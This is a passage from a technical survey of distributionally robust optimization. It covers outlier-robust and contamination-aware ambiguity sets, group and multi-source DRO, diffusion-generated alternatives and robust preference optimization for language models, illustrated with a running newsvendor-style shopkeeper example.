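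Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, combine the two approaches. They assume that the data differ from the true distribution in two ways: small displacements, which the Wasserstein distance measures, and arbitrary changes to a share $\varepsilon$ of the records. Their distance ignores the most damaging share of the mass before measuring the rest:

$$W_p^{\varepsilon}(\hat P,Q)=\min_{P':\;\mathrm{TV}(P',\hat P)\le\varepsilon}W_p(P',Q),$$

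where TV is the total variation distance. A ball in this distance is the union of ordinary Wasserstein balls around every $P'$ within $\varepsilon$ of the data, so the centre itself can vary.

On its own, this set is far too large. Moving 2% of the probability to an enormous demand costs nothing in the new distance, so the shopkeeper's worst-case loss would be infinite. Nietert and colleagues therefore keep only distributions that satisfy a condition on their spread, usually a bounded covariance matrix. For a Wasserstein-1 ball of radius $r$ and $d$ uncertain quantities, each with a variance of at most 1, the regret is then at most a constant times

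$$L^*\big(r+\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}\big),$$

with $L^*$ again the Lipschitz constant at the best decision. The square root comes from the limit on spread. If the standard deviation is at most $\sigma$, a share $\varepsilon$ of days can lie as far as about $\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ from the mean, and hiding or inventing such days moves the distribution by about $\varepsilon\times\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon=\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. With thinner tails, like those of a normal distribution, the second term shrinks almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$. They also prove a matching lower bound: for some families of losses, no method can improve on the rate $r+\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ under bounded covariance.

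For computation, they use a version in which the adversary deletes a share $\varepsilon$ of the records, and the remaining distribution must stay within a root-mean-square distance $\sigma$ of a robust estimate of the mean. Suppose the shopkeeper sets $\varepsilon=2\%$, a radius of zero and $\sigma=12$. Without the limit $\sigma$, the adversary would delete low-cost days and keep all the false demands of around 400, but that would give a spread of about 44. With the limit, the false demands can have a total probability of only about 0.05%, and the certified value falls from 30.0 to 13.1.

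She needs a little more protection if someone chose which days to alter, because deleting the false records would leave out the real demands they replaced. For normal demand, a radius of 0.5 covers the missing demands, and the certified value becomes about 14.6. But if she knows only that the spread is at most 45, the adversary can keep every false record and delete the cheapest days instead. Her certified value at radius zero is then 30.7, slightly worse than with no protection.

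Another approach is to clean the data first and then place an ordinary ball around the result. Nietert and colleagues show that this can achieve the same bound if the centre is the distribution closest to the data, in their distance, among those that satisfy the condition on spread. However, they know of no efficient way to compute that centre from a finite sample. When they used an estimate that is easier to compute, which repeatedly filters out suspicious records, they found the resulting risk highly suboptimal.

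Their main experiment is a linear regression with 10 to 100 records. They added 0.1 to every outcome and replaced 10% of the records with large values that contradicted the true relationship. They designed this corruption so that the regret of ordinary Wasserstein DRO would grow without limit as the false values grew. The outlier-robust method had low regret when the assumed share of corrupted records was 10% or 20%, but not when it was zero. They measured regret on the correct versions of the same records, so the experiment tests resistance to corruption and gives little evidence about performance on new data.

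The decision-maker also has to choose the settings. Upper limits on the corrupted share, the spread and the displacement are enough for a guarantee, but the guarantee is weaker when the limits are loose. To match the best bound efficiently, she needs at least a rough value for the size of the displacement and for either the corrupted share or the spread.

### Cleaning first and covering the shift afterwards

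Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) argue in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that one ambiguity set should not cover both corrupted data and distribution shift. In their model, an adversary inspects the training records and replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of them. Separately, the target distribution may lie up to a Wasserstein distance $r$ from the distribution that generated the correct records.

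The analysis covers linear prediction models whose loss is convex and has a bounded slope, and it allows the features to shift but not the labels. For these models, the worst-case expected loss over a Wasserstein-1 ball equals the expected loss under the centre plus a penalty on the coefficients. The penalty does not depend on the records, so corruption affects only the expected loss. To minimize the expected loss, the algorithm repeatedly averages over the records with a robust estimator. With a number of records roughly proportional to $d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features, the error in the worst-case loss is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and does not grow with $d$.

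The shopkeeper can apply the same idea. Suppose mean demand will rise to 106 and her old records contain the false 2%. If she fits the median and then uses a radius of 6 for the shift, she certifies about 30.7. A single ball around the uncorrected records would need a radius of about 10.8 to contain the target, and it would certify about 62.5.

Li and colleagues make two main objections to the earlier method. The first is that its error grows with the dimension $d$. This is less serious for linear models, because Nietert and colleagues prove a version in which $d$ is replaced by the number of linear combinations of the data on which the best loss depends. Sampling error can still depend on the dimension. The second objection is that, as the radius shrinks to zero, the method concentrates on the records with the largest losses, which are often the false ones. Li and colleagues state the method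 without the condition on spread, and the shopkeeper's results of 13.1 and 30.7 show how much that condition matters.

### Separate balls for noise, corruption and sampling error

Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, do not try to identify false records. They distinguish sampling error, small noise in every record, and the complete corruption of a few records. The Lévy-Prokhorov part of their set covers the last two. For a single uncertain quantity and noise of at most $b$, it uses

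$$\mathrm{LP}_b(\hat P,P')=\min_\gamma\;\Pr_\gamma\big(|Z'-\hat Z|>b\big),$$

the smallest share of the probability that has to move further than $b$. A limit of $\alpha$ therefore allows every record to be off by $b$ and a share $\alpha$ to be wrong by any amount. The Kullback-Leibler part covers sampling error, and the full set is

$$\mathcal P=\big\{Q:\;\mathrm{LP}_b(\hat P,P')\le\alpha\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{KL}(P',Q)\le r\ \text{ for some }P'\big\}.$$

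This order suits records that someone alters after the sales take place. If a faulty till distorts the distribution the records come from, the two parts go in the opposite order.

In the worst case for a given decision, the adversary replaces the share $\alpha$ of records with the lowest loss with the highest-loss outcome, then moves every remaining record by up to $b$ in the direction that increases the loss. Bennouna and Van Parys show that the certified value comes from a likelihood ball centred on this altered distribution, so corruption and noise determine the ball's centre and sampling error determines its radius.

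Suppose the shopkeeper takes 0 and 500 as the limits of demand, allows for 2% corruption, and ignores noise and sampling error. With the false records in her data, she orders 107.7 and certifies a cost of 53.6, though her true cost is 12.8. The set has kept the demands of around 400 and added another 2% of days with demand of 500.

Bennouna and Van Parys prove that any rule with the same guarantee for every possible distribution must certify at least as much, so the figure of 53.6 is not the result of a loose analysis. The difference between it and the earlier 13.1 is therefore the value of knowing a limit on the spread of demand. Without a ceiling on demand, the certified value would be infinite. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) aims to make contamination-based sets usable with unbounded outcomes, but it addresses contamination in the outcomes that follow the decision, not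 in the records.

With $N$ records, the probability that the combined set's certified value is too low for at least one decision falls roughly as $e^{-rN}$, however many decisions there are. As with the likelihood ball alone, the guarantee for small samples is much weaker. If the shopkeeper divides the range of demand into 50 equal intervals, the paper's finite-sample bound gives 95% reliability with 100 records only when $r$ is at least about 3.0, while with 10,000 records an $r$ of 0.03 is enough.

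In a portfolio problem with real stock prices, Bennouna and Van Parys report that their method balanced risk and return significantly better than four alternatives, including DRO with a Wasserstein or a Kullback-Leibler ball alone. Nobody knows how many of those prices were wrong, so the result does not directly test resistance to corruption. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, tested that resistance on the standard image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10. They corrupted some training data, slightly perturbed the test images, did both, or did neither. They report that in all four settings their method outperformed defences against each kind of corruption and combinations of those defences. They chose the protection parameters by validation, which could be misleading if the validation data were also corrupt.

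Evidence on corruption combined with a real shift is still limited. The image experiments come close, but they slightly perturb each test image rather than change the population. In the regression experiment of Nietert and colleagues, the displacement was small, at 0.1, and the method was given its size.

### The case for a vetted centre

A decision-maker could avoid contaminated updates by checking one data set thoroughly and fixing the centre there, so that nobody could move it by altering later records. Suppose mean demand has risen to 106. The shopkeeper can keep her old centre, which she has checked, or use the empirical distribution of many new records, 2% of which are 300 units too high.

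The new records lead to a better decision. She orders 113.2 and pays 12.7 a day, compared with 15.3 under the old centre. Her orders would become as costly as those under the old centre only if about 18% of the new records were far too high. The old centre gives a better certificate, however. Both centres are 6 units from the target and need a radius of 6 to contain it, but the certificate is 30.7 with the old one and 48.0 with the new one. If she instead estimated both the mean and the standard deviation of a normal distribution from the new records, her order would rise to 141.1 and cost about 35 a day, so the old centre would also give the better decision.

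The old centre has this advantage only if the check worked. If 2% of its records are false, that share stays at 2% while the centre is fixed, whereas doubling the data with correct records would reduce it to 1%. The fixed centre's distance from the target can also grow, so a radius that was once large enough may become too small.

She can use both data sets. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* recommends choosing an ambiguity set for each source that suits the likely fault in its data, and protecting only against distributions that belong to all the sets. Here she could use a type-2 Wasserstein ball of radius 6 around the old centre to allow for the shift, and a total variation ball of radius 2% around the new records to allow for the false entries. The target belongs to both balls, but the new distribution as recorded lies outside the Wasserstein ball because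 it is at least 12 units from the old centre. She still needs to know limits on the shift and on the share of corrupted records.

### Telling a shift from contamination

Comparing the mean with the median can sometimes distinguish false records from a real shift in demand. A real rise of 6 in every day's demand moves both by 6, while the false records move the mean by 6 and the median by only 0.3. But this comparison works because the false values are extreme. Someone who can alter a share of the records could make them resemble a real shift instead.

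Suppose the recorded distribution is an equal mixture of the normal distributions with means 100 and 106. The total variation distance between those two is 0.236, so the mixture is 0.118 from each. If up to 12% of the records may be false, the shopkeeper cannot tell whether true mean demand is 100 or 106, even with unlimited records. If at most 2% may be false, she can still confuse means up to about 1 unit apart, but an error of that size hardly affects her costs.

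Rare events are harder to handle, because a street festival on 2% of days could raise demand to about 400 and produce records that look exactly like the false ones. Bennouna and Van Parys point out that identifying outliers is sound only under structural assumptions about the true distribution, such as normality or bounded variance. The shopkeeper's limit of 12 on the spread is one such assumption. If the festivals are real, the limit is false, and the order she certified at 13.1 costs her about 30 a day. Delivery notes or a separate stock count might show whether the festivals are real, but more sales records from the same till cannot.

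## The centre in the training of machine-learning models

When DRO trains a predictive model, the decision is the model's parameters, and the uncertain outcome is a labelled example, such as a photograph and the correct name for what it shows. The training set takes the place of the shopkeeper's sales records, and its empirical distribution is nearly always the centre. Machine-learning researchers seldom report a certified value and instead measure accuracy on data that differ from the training set. Their experiments therefore show whether a set around a fixed centre produces a better model, but not whether the set contains the target.

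### Balls around the training set

In a Kullback-Leibler ball around the training set, the adversary can only reweight the examples. If example $i$ has loss $\ell_i$, its worst-case weight is

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ falls as the radius grows. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, use this formula to train language models.

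Suppose 90% of the examples have a loss of 0.2 and the other 10%, a rare group, have a loss of 1. At $\tau=0.5$, the rare group's weight rises from 10% to about 35%. *Contextures* (2025) describes another form of DRO, conditional value at risk, which trains the model on the worst fraction of the data. If that fraction is 20%, the rare group makes up half of it, so its weight is 50%.

The centre stays fixed during training, even though the weights change as the model improves. At each step the adversary picks a different distribution from the same set, whose centre is determined by the training data.

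A large neural network may fit every training example almost perfectly. Its average loss is then close to zero under any weights, so the adversary can barely raise it by reweighting. *Contextures* cites a large empirical study in which reweighting did no better than ordinary training on most real data sets. When some examples do keep a high loss, they may be mislabelled.

A Wasserstein ball also lets the adversary alter the examples. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) compares training against such an adversary with ordinary training, in simulations where the probability of a shift rises from 0 to 0.25. Under squared error, the robust method's loss on the standard test set was 9.7% lower without any shift and 4.8% lower at the highest shift probability. On a perturbed test set, the reduction stayed between about 10% and 11%. Much of the benefit therefore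 probably came from less overfitting, which would help with or without a shift.

### Mixtures of known groups

Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues (2020) helped to establish, uses a set of a different kind. The training data fall into $m$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$, and the model solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{g=1}^m w_g\,\mathbb E_{P_g}[\ell(\theta,Z)],$$

where $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $w$ can be any non-negative weights that add up to 1. For a given model, the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In the example above, the rare group would start with a weight of 100%.

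This set has no single centre. It treats every mixture of the groups alike, regardless of each group's share of the training data. The group distributions themselves are fixed, and the set contains only mixtures of them. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical reason for ignoring the shares. Its groups are patients who had different combinations of tests, and each group's size reflects how often doctors ordered that combination at the time of data collection. Clinical practice may change, and even if it does not, the average loss can be low while predictions for a small group are poor.

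Group DRO's early successes came in settings where the training set contained labelled examples of every group. A well-known benchmark of this kind is Waterbirds, from Sagawa's work, where the model classifies birds and the background is a misleading clue because it usually matches the type of bird. In CelebA and Colored MNIST, the misleading clues are gender and colour. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* makes these benchmarks harder by training on the three larger groups and testing on the smallest. The table gives accuracy on the smallest group in per cent.

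| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, three groups | 48.4 | 35.5 | 0.9 |
| Group DRO, three groups | 61.4 | 63.0 | 3.4 |
| The paper's method, three groups and unlabelled target images | 87.3 | 85.0 | 7.5 |
| Group DRO, labelled examples of all four | 90.6 | 89.3 | 73.1 |

Group DRO helps with the unseen group, but far less than when that group is in the training data. The paper's own method closes most of the gap on two benchmarks. It places the inputs' centre on the unlabelled target images, which makes that part of the centre adaptive, and lets each image's features move a limited distance. On Colored MNIST, where colour is almost perfectly misleading, unlabelled images hardly help. The researchers also chose the method's settings using ten labelled target examples per class. Without those examples, its accuracy on the three benchmarks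 fell to 83.3%, 76.0% and 4.9%.

Accuracy on the worst group can depend heavily on whether the ambiguity set is a general ball or a set of group mixtures. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) trains models to predict from census records whether people earn more than $50,000, with a shift in education between training and test data. One group, Black people with high incomes, makes up only about 1% of the data. Accuracy on the worst group was 8% with ordinary training, 3% with DRO that ignores the groups, and 56% with group DRO. DRO without groups failed at every radius tested. The paper's own method, which also allows for errors in each group's distribution, reached 61%, though this result and group DRO's overlap within their reported spreads of 4 and 6 percentage points.

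However, someone has to define the groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) varies the grouping on four data sets and finds that some groupings improve fairness, while others lower the accuracy of the worst group and widen the gap between groups.

### Several sources and prior weights

If each group is a source, such as a hospital or a shop, the same set covers every mixture of the sources. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues began a line of research on whether a single model can do well on all these mixtures. *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (2017) starts with one predictor for each source, with a loss of at most $\epsilon$ on that source. It combines them by giving each predictor more weight on inputs that are common in its source. The paper proves that one fixed combination, which can be chosen without knowing the mixture, has a loss of at most $\epsilon+\delta$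 on every mixture, where $\delta$ can be as small as one likes.

This works because the input helps identify an example's source. The shopkeeper has no such input. If mean demand were 100 at one shop and 112 at another, with a standard deviation of 10 at both, each shop could achieve an expected cost of 12.7 with its own order, but no single order would keep the expected cost below 14.9 at both. One model can match the best predictor for every source only if the sources agree on the outcome wherever their inputs overlap.

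When a compromise is unavoidable, prior knowledge about the mixture can make it less severe. Suppose the shopkeeper has long records from two old shops, both with mean demand of 100. The standard deviation is 10 at the steady shop and 20 at the erratic one. Each day at her new shop resembles a day at one of the two, in unknown proportions. She can allow every mixture, as group DRO does, or she can use her belief that 20% of days will be erratic and allow only mixtures with between 10% and 30% erratic days. The 20% then acts as the centre for the mixture, and the 10 percentage points as the radius.

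| Erratic days allowed | Order | Certified value | True cost if 20% are erratic | True cost if 80% are erratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 113.5 | 25.4 | 17.2 | 23.4 |
| 10% to 30% | 108.1 | 16.9 | 15.5 | 23.7 |

If her belief is right, it reduces the conservatism from 8.2 to 1.4 and saves her 1.7 a day. If 80% of the days turn out to be erratic, her order costs only 0.3 more than the cautious one, but her certificate is 6.8 too low, so the wrong prior harms the guarantee much more than the decision.

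*Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) lets users restrict the source weights in this way and permits every mixture by default. Users without expert knowledge can derive the restriction from a small labelled sample of the target, which makes the prior adaptive. In the paper's simulations, this method and group DRO both performed consistently whether the sources supplied equal or very unequal amounts of data. The paper's method produced models that suited the target better than group DRO's because it also used unlabelled target inputs.

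In the Waterbirds experiments, the researchers also kept the source weights within a chosen radius of a reference vector. This vector can express how relevant each source is, but they gave all sources equal weight in it. They recommend a large radius when no prior knowledge is available. Their results therefore support using mixtures, but do not show whether an informative prior improves on an uninformative one.

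### Alternatives from a diffusion model

Mixtures and reweighted examples contain nothing that the training data lack. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025), Wen and Yang use a diffusion model to generate new examples. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in many small steps. Let $\theta$ now be its parameters and $P_\theta$ the distribution of the data it generates. Its training loss $J(\theta,S_0)$ is low if it is good at removing noise from noisy copies of the training data $S_0$. Their method, D-DRO, solves

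$$\min_{v}\;\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb E_{P_\theta}[\ell(v,Z)]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad J(\theta,S_0)\le\epsilon,$$

where $v$ is the parameters of the predictor that they want to make robust.

The training data are the centre, and the diffusion model supplies the alternatives. A limit on $J$ also limits $\mathrm{KL}(P_0,P_\theta)$, where $P_0$ is the distribution behind the training data. This is the likelihood divergence, so the alternatives can include outcomes that never occurred in training. The bound on the divergence is the budget $\epsilon$ plus an approximation error and a constant, so $\epsilon$ is not exactly a radius. The algorithm also uses a diffusion model fitted to the training data as the reference for the adversary's updates. Errors in that fitted model can influence which alternatives the adversary finds, even though the model is not the centre in the formula.

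The algorithm first adjusts $\theta$ to raise the predictor's expected loss, with a penalty that grows when $J$ exceeds its budget. It then generates a data set from the adjusted model, trains the predictor on it, and repeats the cycle.

Wen and Yang test the method by forecasting the carbon intensity of electricity, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour. They train on Californian data from 2023 and 2024 and test on 14 data sets from California in earlier years and from Texas, Queensland and Britain. The table gives the mean squared error.

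| Method | Average over 14 test sets | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| Kullback-Leibler DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Ordinary training with generated data added | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| D-DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

D-DRO has the lowest error on every test set. The most informative comparison is with the method that trains on generated data, because that method uses a diffusion model but no adversary. Generated data alone reduce the average error by 40%, and D-DRO reduces the remaining error by 40%. Wen and Yang attribute the second reduction to DRO, but greater variety in the data may explain part of it, because D-DRO trained on 15 generated data sets while the method without an adversary reused a single one.

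Some of the improvement also has little to do with distribution shift. The Californian data from 2022 are the closest to the training data, at a Wasserstein distance of 0.024, yet D-DRO's error there is 74% lower than that of ordinary training. Distance from the centre does not reliably predict the error either. D-DRO's largest error, 0.0509, was on Queensland data at a distance of 0.203, while its error on other Queensland data at a distance of 0.305 was 0.0186. When the budget was too small, the generated data stayed too close to the training set, and when it was too large, the predictor became too conservative. Wen and Yang chose the value with the best average performance on validation data sets, which they do not describe. If those data sets had shifts like the ones in the test, their choice would have relied on information that a forecaster may not have.

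*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) extends the construction to other generative models, including variational autoencoders, which compress data and reconstruct them. *3D-Learning* (2026) applies the diffusion version to models whose predictions are used in a later decision. In both, the generated alternatives must stay near a nominal or training distribution, so the centre stays fixed.

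### Preference data for language models

Developers often train a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label that records which response a person or a scoring model prefers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses these comparisons without a separate reward model. For a prompt $s$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, it calculates the margin

$$M=\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|s)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y^-|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|s)}\right]$$

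and minimizes the average of $\ln(1+e^{-M})$. Here $\pi$ gives the response probabilities of the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the same model before preference training.

The centre of the ambiguity set is the distribution of the collected preference data, which covers prompts, pairs of responses and labels. Collecting new preferences moves the centre without changing the reference policy. The reference policy is part of the loss, not the centre, and $\beta$ determines how strongly training ties the model to it. Replacing the reference policy changes the loss for every example but leaves the data the same.

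Xu and colleagues place a Wasserstein or a Kullback-Leibler ball around the preference data and call the resulting methods WDPO and KLDPO. WDPO approximates the worst case by adding a penalty on how sensitive the loss is to changes in the data, and KLDPO gives more weight to comparisons with a high loss. Their error bounds for the robust methods shrink as $n^{-1/4}$ in the sample size $n$, more slowly than their bound for DPO, which shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. They leave open whether a better analysis would remove the difference.

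One experiment trained GPT-2, a small language model, on preferences that mainly rewarded text expressing fear, then moved the test preferences gradually towards anger. DPO did best when the test preferences were close to the training ones, but it deteriorated as they moved apart, while both robust methods remained stable. Another experiment trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on pairs of objectives, such as truthfulness and complexity, and tested it on five objectives, three of them new. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five.

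Their results on general benchmarks are harder to interpret. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 75% on following instructions after KLDPO training, compared with 62% after DPO, and 22% on difficult mathematics, compared with 3%. It did worse on multistep reasoning, with 36% against 44%. But Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, report about 75% on instructions and 20% on mathematics for the same model after ordinary DPO. The two studies used different training data and settings, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Even so, a weak DPO baseline may account for much of the gain that Xu and colleagues report.

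Jian and Yang's own method, TPO, uses three kinds of ball. The first keeps the group weights within a total variation distance of the training proportions, which gives group DRO a centre. The second allows small changes to the numerical representations of the prompts. The third lets the adversary reverse up to a share $\rho$ of the preference labels, which adds $\rho\max\{M,0\}$ to the loss. Ordinary DPO rewards ever larger margins, but with this addition the best margin is finite:

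$$M^*=\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\qquad\text{for }0<\rho<\tfrac12 .$$

At $\rho=5\%$, the best margin is about 2.9.

The experiments cover four shifts: different proportions of six groups, prompts with synonyms substituted, a change in the preferences, and all three together. TPO had the highest average accuracy in every case on both models, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and a Llama model with one billion. WDPO's ball around the preference data did not reliably improve accuracy on its own. Under the combined shift, WDPO had a higher average accuracy than DPO on Qwen (84.2% against 82.6%) but a lower one on Llama (86.7% against 87.4%).

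The separate parts of TPO did not always help most with the shifts they target. When the group proportions changed, protection against group shifts alone raised Qwen's worst-group accuracy from 76.2% to 76.8%, while protection against prompt changes raised it to 80.4%. As in the regression experiments, some of the benefit probably comes from less overfitting.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) protects only against errors in the preference labels. According to the paper, more data is unlikely to settle what people prefer, whereas noise in the prompts and responses matters less under iterative DPO, which keeps updating them. Iterative DPO could therefore provide an adaptive centre for a robust method.

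None of these studies compares a centre fixed at the original preference data with one updated from newer preferences. A fair comparison would keep the reference policy, the radius and the amount of training the same and change only the data. If developers also replaced the reference policy at each update, the loss would change too, and they could not tell whether an improvement came from the new centre or the new loss.
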